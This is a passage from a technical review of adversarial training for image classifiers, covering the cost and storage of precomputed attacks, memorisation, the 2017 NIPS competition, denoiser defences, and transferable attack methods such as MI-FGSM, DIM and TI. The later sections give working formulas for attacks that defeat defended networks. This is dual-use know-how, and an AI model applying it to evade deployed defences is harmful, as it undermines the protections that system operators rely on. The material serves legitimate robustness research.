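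### Cheaper batches, longer runs

Suppose that ensemble adversarial training draws on n sources, one of which is the network being trained. If the developer has precomputed the attacks on the other n − 1, only one batch in n needs a new attack gradient, as Tramèr and colleagues pointed out. Half the images in each batch are attacks, so the average cost per image is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2n}$$

passes, where a pass is one forward and one backward computation. With three sources this is 1.17 passes, and with four it is 1.125. Training only on the network's own single-step attacks takes 1.5. The saving per image is therefore 22 to 25 per cent, and it could never exceed a third, because the training step itself takes one pass.

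Tramèr and colleagues computed every attack during training, so they did not get this saving. We can still use their epoch counts to estimate what precomputing would have saved on Inception v3. The last column gives the total computation in passes through the whole training set.

| Training | Epochs | Passes per image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attacks only | 187 | 1.5 | 281 |
| Ensemble, attacks computed during training | 280 | 1.5 | 420 |
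| Ensemble, two static models, precomputed | 280 | 1.17 | 329 |
| Ensemble, three static models, precomputed | 280 | 1.125 | 318 |

These totals assume that computing an attack gradient takes as much computation as a training step on the same image, that every source model takes as much to run as Inception v3, and that reading stored attacks takes no time. The precomputed rows include two or three extra passes to generate one attack per image on each static model. The first row leaves out the 10,000 steps on clean images that Kurakin and colleagues ran first. Including them would lower its total by about 6.

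Precomputing the attacks would have cut the computation for the ensemble runs by 22 to 24 per cent. They would still have needed 13 to 17 per cent more than training on the network's own attacks, because the network needs many more batches, even though each takes less computation. To match the computation of training on its own attacks, the ensemble run would have had to converge within about 239 epochs with two static models, or 247 with three.

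It might have done so, because precomputing would have removed the need for the smaller batch that Tramèr and colleagues partly blamed for the slow convergence. Their Inception ResNet v2 took only 175 epochs. Training that architecture on its own attacks would require 240 passes if it took 160 epochs, about as many as the baseline network took. A precomputed ensemble run would require only 206 passes.

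### Multi-step attacks and repeated runs

The case for precomputing is stronger with multi-step attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues compared the training time of PubDef, which uses only stored attacks, with that of online adversarial training. If T is the time for one epoch of online training and N is the number of epochs, they estimate

$$t_{\text{PubDef}} \approx 16T + 0.2NT, \qquad t_{\text{online}} = NT$$

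The 16T covers generating the attacks. Making four versions of each training image for each of four source models, with 10 PGD steps per version, takes about as many attack steps as 16 epochs of online training. The 0.2NT covers the training loop, in which the network processes each image twice, once clean and once attacked. Zheng and colleagues' timings support this figure, because the training step took about a tenth of their total time.

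The two methods take equally long when 16 + 0.2N = N, which gives N = 20. Below 20 epochs, generating the attacks takes more time than it saves. At 50 epochs, the length of the ImageNet runs, PubDef takes 26T and online training takes 50T. At 200 epochs, the length of the CIFAR-10 runs, PubDef takes 56T and online training takes 200T.

A developer who trains several networks, for example to compare learning rates, needs the initial 16T only once. For R runs the total is 16T + 0.2RNT, compared with RNT for online training. Five runs of 50 epochs take 66T instead of 250T, so the saving rises from 48 to 74 per cent. It approaches 80 per cent as the number of runs grows. The saving depends on the total number of epochs over all runs, so two runs of 10 epochs are enough to match online training.

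Storing fewer versions also saves computation. With one version per image, generation takes 4T and the break-even point falls to 5 epochs, but accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 drops by half a point. Storing eight versions instead of four raised that accuracy by 1.2 points, but it doubles the computation for generation to 32T and moves the break-even point to 40 epochs.

The 26T estimate is a little low for ImageNet. It is based on four sources, with one drawn at random at each training step. The ImageNet experiments used three sources and got clearly better results from training on all of them at once. Generating attacks on three sources takes 12T. Training on a clean image and three attacked versions takes four passes instead of two, or about 0.4T per epoch. Fifty epochs bring the total to 32T, which is still 36 per cent less than online training.

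The formula also counts every source as needing the same amount of computation. The public CIFAR-10 models included a wide residual network with 70 layers and a width factor of 16, while the defended network had 34 layers and a factor of 10. Computation in such networks grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so an attack step on the larger one takes about five times as much. If one of four sources were this large, the computation needed to generate the attacks would double to 32T.

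The savings from precomputing depend even more on which method it is compared with. The single-step online method of Wong and colleagues takes two passes per image, one for the attack and one for training. Each epoch takes about 0.2T, the same as PubDef's training loop, and no attacks have to be generated beforehand. Precomputing can never take less compute than this, so a developer would need another reason to choose it, such as PubDef's higher accuracy on clean images.

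### How much space the attacks take

Storing one adversarial copy of every ImageNet training image would take about 343 GB uncompressed. This is a rough estimate, not a published measurement. It assumes about 1.28 million images, a count implied by Tramèr and colleagues' training figures, and 268,203 one-byte values for each 299-by-299-pixel image.

| Stored for each image | Size per image | One static model | Three static models |
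|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked image, one byte per value | 268 kB | 343 GB | 1.03 TB |
| The signs of the gradient, one bit per value | 34 kB | 43 GB | 129 GB |

The signs are enough for a single-step attack, because FGSM and Step-LL move every pixel by exactly ε and only the direction varies. The training program can rebuild the attacked image from the original and the signs, except at the rare pixels whose gradient is exactly zero. A multi-step attack can move a pixel by any amount within the budget. With a budget of 16 and whole-number changes, each pixel has 33 possible changes, which take six bits to store. Storing full images for three sources with four versions each, as PubDef does, would take about 4.1 TB at this resolution.

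These amounts fit on ordinary disks but not in the working memory of most machines. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* describes two methods that keep each image's perturbation from the previous epoch, and reports that their memory requirements limit their use on ImageNet. Its ImageNet experiments therefore used a third method, which doesn't store a perturbation for each image. At four bytes per value, a common format during training, one set of ImageNet perturbations would take 1.4 TB.

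Small datasets pose no such problem. In *A Simple Structure For Building A Robust Model*, Tan, Gao and Li (2022) generated six kinds of altered image for 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and stored them in a database before training. At one byte per value, all six sets together take less than a gigabyte. They did this to speed up training, but they give no timings.

### Cropping and flipping

Image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped and flipped versions of each picture, with a new crop in every epoch. A stored perturbation fits only the version the developer computed it for. For example, in the three-pixel classifier introduced earlier, with score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, changing the pixels by −16, +16 and −16 lowers the score by 96. Shifting those changes one place to the right, with the last moving to the front, gives −16, −16 and +16, which helps the classifier by raising the score by 32.

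Zheng and colleagues measured this effect in a method that reuses perturbations from one epoch to the next. In each epoch, the method improves each image's stored perturbation with one gradient step against the current network, then stores the result. To keep the perturbation aligned with the image, it records how it cropped and flipped the image and reverses those operations on the perturbation before storing it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

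| Training | Clean images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No cropping or flipping | 82.5 | 41.6 |
| Cropping and flipping, perturbations not realigned | 91.7 | 42.6 |
| Cropping and flipping, perturbations realigned | 85.7 | 51.0 |

Realigning the perturbations added 8.4 points of accuracy under attack. The high clean accuracy in the middle row suggests that the misaligned perturbations were too weak to train against. Misalignment could weaken attacks from static models even more, because no new gradient step corrects them in each epoch.

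Developers who mainly want shorter training could also use Zheng and colleagues' method, which reuses perturbations stored from earlier epochs, instead of static models. Training took 134 minutes, compared with 2,027 for 10-step PGD, and accuracy under attack was 51.0 per cent instead of 47.1. Using one attack step instead of ten explains only about a 5.5-fold speed-up, so much of the remaining speed-up probably comes from a shorter training schedule. The method works because a network changes little between neighbouring epochs. The network changes faster early in training, which is one reason Zheng and colleagues discarded the stored perturbations and started again every 10 epochs.

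Another solution is to store the crop along with the attack. *A Fast Knowledge Distillation Framework for Visual Recognition* (2021) uses a similar method to train a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. The program computes the large network's outputs in advance for several random crops of each image, saves them with the crop coordinates and other settings, and repeats the same crops when training the small network. This reduces variety, since the network being trained sees only the stored crops.

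Sitawarin and colleagues cropped each image before attacking it, then cropped the attacked image again during training, so that each perturbation moved with its pixels. On ImageNet, they limited the second resizing to keep the images from becoming too small. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which may weaken fine perturbations. It also makes storing perturbations as one-bit signs less convenient, because the blended values lie between −ε and +ε.

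### Learning the stored attacks by heart

Online training generates a new perturbation each time it uses an image. If each image has only one stored attack, the network can fit those particular perturbations without learning to resist others.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, showed that training only on stored attacks can severely reduce accuracy on clean images. They wanted to make published images useless for training, so they attacked every CIFAR-10 image once, using a fixed network, 250 steps of PGD and a budget of 8, and kept the correct labels. A new network trained only on these images classified 99.99 per cent of them correctly. Its accuracy was 6.25 per cent on clean test images, worse than guessing among ten classes, and 6.16 per cent on the clean originals of its training images. Random noise of the same size did little harm, leaving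 test accuracy at 90.5 per cent. On ImageNet, training on the stored attacks lowered clean accuracy from 66.6 to 36.6 per cent.

Fowl and colleagues attribute this to the features of a wrong class that an attack adds to the image. A network trained on many images of dogs with added cat features, all labelled "dog", learns to associate cat features with the label "dog". When they replaced the correct labels with the fixed network's wrong predictions, accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25 to 75.7 per cent.

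Clean images in the training set largely prevent this failure. When half of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, accuracy was 92.2 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for training on the clean half alone. On ImageNet the figures were 61.2 and 62.8 per cent. Ensemble adversarial training and PubDef both include clean images, so neither should collapse this way. PubDef also loses little by storing one version instead of four, which suggests that memorising is a minor problem when the attacker can only transfer attacks.

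Training on stored attacks can leave a model less accurate against an attacker who has its weights than training on no attacks at all. Rivas and Frank (2026, *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*) trained small models to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained one version on the clean records plus ten PGD copies computed on a fixed, ordinary model. The table gives each finished model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) under PGD computed on its own weights at the largest budget tested.

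| Training | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1% | 62.8% |
| Stored PGD copies | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| Online PGD | 71.9% | 74.2% |

The neural network trained on stored copies scored 78.6 per cent on clean records, slightly more than the one trained online, so a test on clean data would not have revealed a problem.

The stored perturbations probably revealed the labels. An attack on the fixed model pushes the values in high earners' records one way and those in low earners' records the other. A new model can learn to use the direction of the push as a clue to the label, and an attacker can then push the other way. Kurakin and colleagues found that this label leaking disappeared with multi-step attacks, perhaps because they are less predictable. But on Rivas and Frank's ordinary models, PGD and FGSM had almost identical effects, so PGD's extra steps added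 little variety. The result comes from very small models, and clean records made up only one eleventh of the training data, compared with half in ensemble adversarial training.

### Changing the budget later

Kurakin and colleagues drew a new budget ε for each training example, but a stored attacked image is fixed to one budget. For single-step attacks, the signs of the gradient can be stored instead. The gradient at the original image does not depend on ε, so the training program can multiply the signs by a different budget each time the image comes up.

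Rescaling is less reliable for multi-step attacks. Halving a perturbation computed for a budget of 16 produces one that fits a budget of 8, but a search limited to 8 from the start might have found a more harmful one. Na and colleagues' cascade training avoids this problem by storing attacks at every budget from 1 to 16. Storing one attack per image at each budget takes about 2.5 GB per static model for CIFAR-10, and would take about 5.5 TB for ImageNet at 299 pixels.

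## The 2017 competition and the denoiser trained on a fixed set of attacks

In 2017 Google Brain ran a public competition in which teams attacked each other's ImageNet classifiers. It was the largest early test of ensemble adversarial training by people outside the group that proposed it. Tramèr and colleagues' network won the first round. The overall winner placed a denoiser, a network that tries to remove perturbations, in front of each of its classifiers. The developers trained the denoisers only on images they had computed and stored in advance.

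### Rules and scoring

The competition was part of NIPS, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes its three tracks. In the non-targeted track, teams wrote programs that altered images so that an unknown classifier would mislabel them. In the targeted track, the programs had to make the classifier give one particular wrong label. In the defence track, teams submitted classifiers. Attackers could not query these classifiers, so they had to rely on attacks transferring from other models.

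The organisers ran all the programs. For each batch of 100 images, they randomly chose a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 and passed it to every attack, which had 500 seconds to finish. They clipped the altered images to the budget and gave them to every defence. Three development rounds used 1,000 images that the teams could download, and the final round in October used 5,000 secret images.

A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks and images:

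$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_{a,k}$$

Here A is the set of attacks, N is the number of images, and c is 1 if the defence labels image k correctly after attack a and 0 otherwise.

The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Attacks that crashed or ran out of time did not count towards the defences' scores. The winning defence labelled 691,044 images correctly, for a score of 95.3 per cent. This implies a maximum of 725,000 images, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images each.

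With 145 attacks, no single attack could change a defence's score by more than 0.7 points. A defence that failed on every image from seven attacks and made no errors on the other 138 would have scored 95.2 per cent, almost the same as the winner's score.

Many of the attacks were also weak. The organisers supplied plain FGSM as a baseline, and it placed 44th in the non-targeted track although it fooled the defences only 34.6 per cent of the time. Even the best targeted attack produced its chosen label only 40.2 per cent of the time. The Japanese company Preferred Networks, whose team came fourth in the non-targeted track, recalls that most teams seemed to compute gradients on known classifiers and add noise along them. A defence fitted to that approach could therefore score very well, even if a few unusual attacks defeated it.

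### The ensemble-trained network before and after its release

Tramèr and colleagues entered their ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, which came first of 70 entries in the first development round with 95.3 per cent. The runner-up scored 89.9 per cent. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy photographs, and the network classified 97.9 per cent of the unaltered ones correctly, compared with 79.8 per cent of the ordinary ImageNet test images. The attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points on average.

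Tramèr and colleagues then released the network's weights, and the organisers used it as a baseline in the final round. Its average fell to 77.3 per cent, which put it in 56th place, and it scored 1.9 per cent against the most damaging attack.

Attackers could now compute attacks on the released network itself, but they had also improved their methods. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, attacked seven networks jointly, including the released one. At a budget of 16, Huang's attack fooled the released network 87.4 per cent of the time. It also fooled Tramèr and colleagues' two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, which Huang had held out, 62.8 and 58.1 per cent of the time. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, no transferred attack had pushed the error of either network above 34 per cent. The gap is large, though the figures are not strictly comparable because Huang used only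 images that an ordinary Inception v3 classified correctly.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the five best defences, the entry with the best result against its worst attack, and the released network. The last column gives the median time to classify 100 images.

| Rank | Defence | Average over attacks | Worst attack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3 | 11.8 | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 | 126 |
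| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5 | 26.7 | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2 | 29.2 | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | 6.8 | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 | 17 |
| 56 | Released network alone | 77.3 | 1.9 | 17 |

Most of the top entries built on the released network. The iyswim team resized each image at random, padded it with a random border of zeros, and averaged the network's answers over 30 such versions. This raised the network's average accuracy from 77.3 to 92.4 per cent without further training. Moraes also altered images at random before passing them to the network, but this took no longer than running the network alone.

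Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who competed as erko, replaced each pixel with the median of a two-by-two window and averaged the answers of several adversarially trained networks. Berdibekov's measurements help to explain why such simple changes worked. An attack computed jointly on four adversarially trained networks, including the released one, made the released network misclassify 94.4 per cent of images without the filter and 30.6 per cent with it. But against an attack computed on seven ordinary networks, the filter raised the error from 23.8 to 30.6 per cent. The filter seems to have disrupted perturbations tailored to the network's weights without making the network more robust in general.

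Berdibekov pointed out that these were not true white-box attacks, because they ignored the filter. The iyswim team noted that the attackers did not know about its random resizing and padding during the competition. The final scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these defences would work against adaptive attackers.

### A denoiser trained on stored attacks

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won with a method that Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) describe in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. Their denoiser is a U-net, a network that shrinks an image to coarse features and then rebuilds it, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

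Liao and colleagues first trained the denoiser to make each cleaned image x̂ match the original x pixel by pixel:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \|\hat{x} - x\|_1$$

This removed much of the noise but did not always help the classifier. On attacks computed from Inception v3 and related models at a budget of 16, the average difference from the original image fell by more than 60 per cent, but Inception v3's accuracy also fell, from 14.4 to 13.8 per cent. The remaining noise was small in the pixels but grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, until it was nearly as large as the noise from an uncleaned attack.

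They therefore compared the classifier's outputs instead of the pixels. If f(x) is the list of scores that the classifier computes just before converting them to probabilities, the new loss is

$$L_{\text{guided}} = \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\|_1$$

In each training step, the program cleans a stored attacked image with the denoiser, runs the cleaned image and the original through the classifier, and adjusts the denoiser to bring the two sets of scores closer. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the method needs no labels. The cleaned images contain more pixel noise than the attacked ones, because the denoiser removes part of the attack but also adds a perturbation that moves the classifier back towards its answer for the original image.

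Liao and colleagues built the training set by attacking 30,000 photographs, 30 from each of ImageNet's thousand classes, in seven ways. They ran FGSM separately on three ordinarily trained models (an Inception v3, an Inception ResNet v2 and a 50-layer ResNet), then attacked all three jointly with FGSM and with two-, four- and eight-step I-FGSM. Each attack used a random whole-number budget from 1 to 16. This produced 210,000 stored images, which would take up about 56 GB uncompressed at 299 by 299 pixels.

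Like PubDef, the denoiser trains only on precomputed attacks. In TSAIL's public code, *Guided-Denoise*, one script runs the attacks and saves the images, and another trains the denoiser on them.

Training the denoiser took at most 30 passes through the stored set, or 6.3 million images, compared with 360 million for Tramèr and colleagues' Inception v3 networks. Much of that difference comes from starting with a classifier already trained on all of ImageNet. A developer who has such a classifier saves computation, but the comparison does not show that denoising takes less computation than training a robust classifier from scratch.

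### Comparison with ensemble adversarial training

Liao and colleagues put their denoiser in front of an ordinary Inception v3 and compared the combination with the Inception v3 that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with two static models. They used 10,000 new photographs and computed the held-out attacks, FGSM and four-step I-FGSM, on Inception v4. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Clean images | Held-out attacks, budget 4 | Held-out attacks, budget 16 |
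|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Denoiser with pixel loss | 75.3 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| Denoiser with guided loss | 76.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

At a budget of 16, the guided denoiser led by 10.2 points and lost only half a point of clean accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of denoising, because the denoiser had trained on multi-step attacks, on one more static model and on larger budgets, which averaged 8.5 instead of a little under 6.

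The lead also came mostly from single-step attacks. The supplement by Liao and colleagues breaks down the results by attack and adds a harder test, in which they attacked five networks jointly, including one that was ensemble-trained. All attacks in the next table have a budget of 16.

| Attack | No defence | Ensemble adversarial training | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from Inception v4 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 74.0 |
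| I-FGSM, 4 steps, from Inception v4 | 34.7 | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| FGSM from five networks | 33.6 | 50.2 | 70.5 |
| I-FGSM, 8 steps, from five networks | 22.8 | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that their method still wins "by a large margin" on the five-network attacks. This is true for FGSM, but the two defences perform equally well against the eight-step attack at this budget.

Two further experiments suggest that the denoiser learned what common perturbations look like, largely independently of the photographs and the classifier. In one, Liao and colleagues trained it on 750 of ImageNet's classes and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy on held-out attacks at a budget of 16 was 72.2 per cent, against 41.7 per cent without the denoiser. In the other, they put a denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, and the ResNet's accuracy rose from 48.6 to 72.7 per cent. This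 makes the denoiser easy to reuse, but also gives reason to doubt that it would work on unfamiliar kinds of perturbation.

The paper also reports 69.2 per cent accuracy on "white-box" attacks at a budget of 16. Those attacks had access to the weights of Inception v3 but ignored the denoiser, and according to a footnote, "oblivious" would be a better name. The denoiser had been trained on both attack settings, though with different photographs. Athalye and Carlini later attacked the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to zero (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2018).

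### The winning entry and its worst attack

For the competition, TSAIL trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' outputs. Two of the four classifiers were Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained networks. The denoisers compared features from each classifier's last convolutional layer instead of its final scores. The two methods had worked about equally well in the paper's tests.

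The training set again held 210,000 images, but this time TSAIL processed 15,000 photographs in 14 ways, with a fixed budget of 16. One of the 14 left the image unchanged and another added random noise. Most of the others were multi-step attacks on seven or eight public networks at once, including all three ensemble-trained ones. Rival teams were likely to attack the same networks in similar ways. TSAIL knew this approach well, since it also won both attack tracks with a multi-step method. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes that method.

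The choice helped the entry's average accuracy, but one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8 per cent. That attack barely affected the ranking because it lowered TSAIL's average only from 95.9 to 95.3 per cent. Moraes's entry averaged 8.1 points less but kept at least 53.6 per cent accuracy against every attack, the highest minimum of all 107 defences. These minimums are averages over the four budgets, so accuracy at a budget of 16 was probably lower.

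The competition report does not identify the attack that did the most damage to TSAIL's winning defence, but a later test suggests two candidates. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) ran five of the best 2017 attacks against the defence and found it vulnerable mainly to those of Preferred Networks and a competitor called toshi_k.

Preferred Networks had trained a neural network to turn a photograph directly into an adversarial example. Its perturbations flattened fine textures and added shapes like jigsaw pieces. A participant re-ranked the competition's results with a method modelled on Google's PageRank, and this attack came first. The company took this as a sign that the attack worked especially well against the top defences. None of TSAIL's 14 training settings used a similar attack.

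Tramèr and colleagues observe that defences incorporating ensemble adversarial training did better against the attack that hurt them most. The table only partly supports this. Moraes's entry fits the pattern, but TSAIL's also used ensemble-trained networks, and the released network on its own had the lowest worst-case result shown. Moraes's random changes must account for much of the difference, perhaps because attackers had computed their perturbations on the network without those changes.

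### Scoring against the strongest attack on each image

As with Tramèr and colleagues' 20 transferred attacks, accuracy under the worst single attack does not cover attackers who switch methods from image to image. Xie and colleagues used a stricter rule, which they call "all-or-nothing". An image counts as correct only if the defence labels it correctly after every attack. In the notation of the competition score, the two measures are

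$$\text{worst attack} = \min_{a \in A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_{a,k}, \qquad \text{all-or-nothing} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{a \in A} c_{a,k}$$

Suppose a defence is tested on four images and three attacks. The first attack fools it only on image 1, the second only on image 2, and the third only on images 3 and 4. The defence is right in 8 of 12 cases, so its average accuracy is 67 per cent. Its accuracy under the worst attack is 50 per cent. But every image is misclassified under at least one attack, so its all-or-nothing score is zero.

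Under this rule, the 2017 winner scored 0.04 per cent against the five attacks, and 13.4 per cent without the two most damaging ones. A ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues had trained by online adversarial training, with 30 PGD steps per image, scored 43.1 per cent. The test used a budget of 32, twice the maximum used in the competition or in training either defence, so it exaggerates how badly the winner would have done in 2017. Adversarial training took about 52 hours on 128 graphics cards and lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy from 78.9 to 62.3 per cent.

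A successor competition in 2018 used the all-or-nothing rule, again with a budget of 32. Xie and colleagues' method, which combines online adversarial training with denoising inside the network, won with 50.6 per cent against 48 attacks. The runner-up scored 40.8 per cent, and every other entry scored below 10 per cent.

Adding weak attacks to a test can raise a defence's average but cannot raise either of the stricter scores. A developer who trains on precomputed attacks should therefore publish accuracy under each attack, along with the all-or-nothing score. The test should include attacks that work differently from those in the training set, since new photographs or a new source model alone would not have exposed the denoiser's weakness. If the defence is randomised, the developer should also run each attacked image through it several times, because a real attacker may be able to submit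 the same image repeatedly.

Another way to keep weak attacks from inflating a score is to leave them out. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which *Guessing Smart* (2018) describes, continuously tested defences against the five best current attacks, and attacks against the five best current defences. Attackers could query a model 1,000 times per image, and the score was the median size of the perturbation needed to fool it. But almost half the images could be very easy to attack without affecting the median.

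## Testing against stronger transferred attacks

Attackers without access to the weights of Tramèr and colleagues' networks now fool the same networks far more often than they did in 2017. In the original held-out test, single-step FGSM fooled the networks more often than any multi-step attack did. Within two years, other researchers had developed multi-step attacks that transferred between models.

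Results for the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, the most robust of the three networks, show how much this mattered. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* used 1,000 images from the 2017 competition and a budget of 16. It computed each attack jointly on four ordinary networks: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. The table gives the success rate, the percentage of attacked images that the defended network misclassified.

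| Attack | Without smoothing | With smoothing (TI) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 13.4 | 31.6 |
| MI-FGSM: ten steps with momentum | 32.8 | 69.6 |
| DIM: momentum and random resizing | 45.9 | 78.0 |

### Momentum

At each step, I-FGSM follows the sign of the current gradient and ignores all earlier ones. MI-FGSM, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* introduced, keeps a running total g of the gradients and follows the sign of the total:

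$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The total starts at zero, and the step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps. Gradients vary greatly in size from step to step, so the attack divides each one by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the total. With μ = 0 the attack is the same as I-FGSM. With μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally, and attacks transferred best near this value.

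Suppose an attack takes four steps of 4, and the scaled gradients at one pixel are +3, −1, +2 and −1. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. The running totals are all positive (3, 2, 4 and 3), so MI-FGSM raises the pixel at every step and uses the full budget of 16.

The paper attributes the better transfer to steadier directions, which carry the attack past narrow loss peaks that exist in only one network. It also mentions a simpler possibility, that steadier steps produce larger perturbations, as they do in this example. Its experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

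Momentum made attacks much more successful against ordinary networks. Attacks computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 28.2 per cent of the time with FGSM, 22.8 per cent with ten-step I-FGSM and 48.8 per cent with MI-FGSM. But momentum achieved little against the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 when attacks were computed on a single source model. Attacks from the best of four sources succeeded 15.7 per cent of the time.

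### Attacking several sources at once

To attack K networks jointly, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* averages the scores that they compute just before converting them to probabilities:

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The attack computes one loss from the averaged scores and follows its gradient. An attacker could average the networks' probabilities or losses instead, but those attacks transferred less well. When the researchers ran MI-FGSM on three networks and tested the resulting examples on a held-out Inception v3, the attack succeeded 87.9 per cent of the time with averaged scores, 83.3 per cent with averaged probabilities and 81.9 per cent with averaged losses.

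Tramèr and colleagues found that combining their three held-out models did not make the attacks stronger. The momentum paper's results suggest that, at least for FGSM, this is because a single step often failed to find a perturbation that fooled even the source networks. Its test against the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 used six sources, including the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks. FGSM fooled the combined sources 36.2 per cent of the time and the target 6.4 per cent. Twenty steps of MI-FGSM fooled the combined sources 99.7 per cent of the time and the target 23.3 per cent. Plain I-FGSM also beat FGSM on the target, fooling it 9.9 per cent of the time.

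### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed an idea from ordinary training, where random changes to the images keep a network from fitting them too closely. Their attack changes the image at random before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation doesn't fit the source network too closely:

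$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, R(x_t; p), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, R(x_t; p), y)\|_1}$$

With probability p, the function R enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330, placing the image at a random position. Otherwise R leaves the image unchanged. The attack backpropagates the gradient through the resizing to the original pixels and updates them as MI-FGSM does. Later papers call the method DIM. The iyswim team had used the same resizing and padding as a defence in the 2017 competition.

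Xie and colleagues crafted attacks on six networks jointly, with a perturbation budget of 15, and tested them on a seventh, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. I-FGSM succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time. Adding momentum raised this to 15.8 per cent, while adding random resizing instead raised it more, to 30.4 per cent. Adding both raised it to 39.4 per cent.

They also tested the attack on six targets from the competition and reported an average success rate of 73.0 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent for MI-FGSM. Three of the targets were also source models for the attack, and both methods fooled them more than 90 per cent of the time. On the three actual competition entries, the average rose from 35.7 to 51.4 per cent, a much larger gain than across all six targets.

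### Smoothing the gradient

The translation-invariant attack, or TI, looks for a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. If T_ij shifts an image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, the attack maximises a weighted sum of losses over all shifts of up to k pixels:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i,j=-k}^{k} w_{ij}\, L\big(\theta, T_{ij}(x'), y\big)$$

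Computing this directly takes one gradient for each shift, or 225 gradients per step for k = 7. The paper reduces this to one.

First, the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient for each shifted image has to move back by the same distance to line up with the original pixels:

$$\nabla_{x'} L\big(\theta, T_{ij}(x'), y\big) = T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla_u L(\theta, u, y)\big|_{u = T_{ij}(x')}\Big)$$

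Next, the paper assumes that a small shift leaves the gradient nearly unchanged, so the gradient at the unshifted image can replace the one at each shifted image:

$$\nabla_u L(\theta, u, y)\big|_{u = T_{ij}(x')} \approx \nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)$$

What remains is a weighted sum of shifted copies of a single gradient, which is a convolution of that gradient with a grid of weights W, called the kernel:

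$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big) = W * \nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)$$

In practice, the attacker blurs the gradient before using it. With FGSM, the complete attack is

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

TI-DIM applies the same blur to each gradient that DIM computes. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of +4, −2 and +4, and the kernel gives the middle pixel half the weight and each neighbour a quarter. The smoothed gradient in the middle is 1 − 1 + 1 = +1. The attack now raises the middle pixel along with its neighbours instead of lowering it, which makes the perturbation smoother.

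The assumption in the third step is doubtful. The paper supports it by showing that the loss changes little when images shift by up to 10 pixels. But if shifting the image did not change the loss at all, the gradient would shift with the image. Shifting the gradient back would then recover the original exactly, so averaging over shifts would produce no blur. The derivation is therefore better read as the motivation for the method than as an explanation of why it works.

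The experiments are much stronger. The paper used a 15-by-15 Gaussian kernel because success rates stopped rising beyond that size. The kernel gives the largest weights to the smallest shifts. Smoothing more than doubled the success of FGSM and MI-FGSM against the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 and raised that of DIM by 32 percentage points, with hardly any extra computation. TI-DIM also did better with several source models, succeeding 78.0 per cent of the time with all four, compared with between 37.4 and 59.5 per cent with one.

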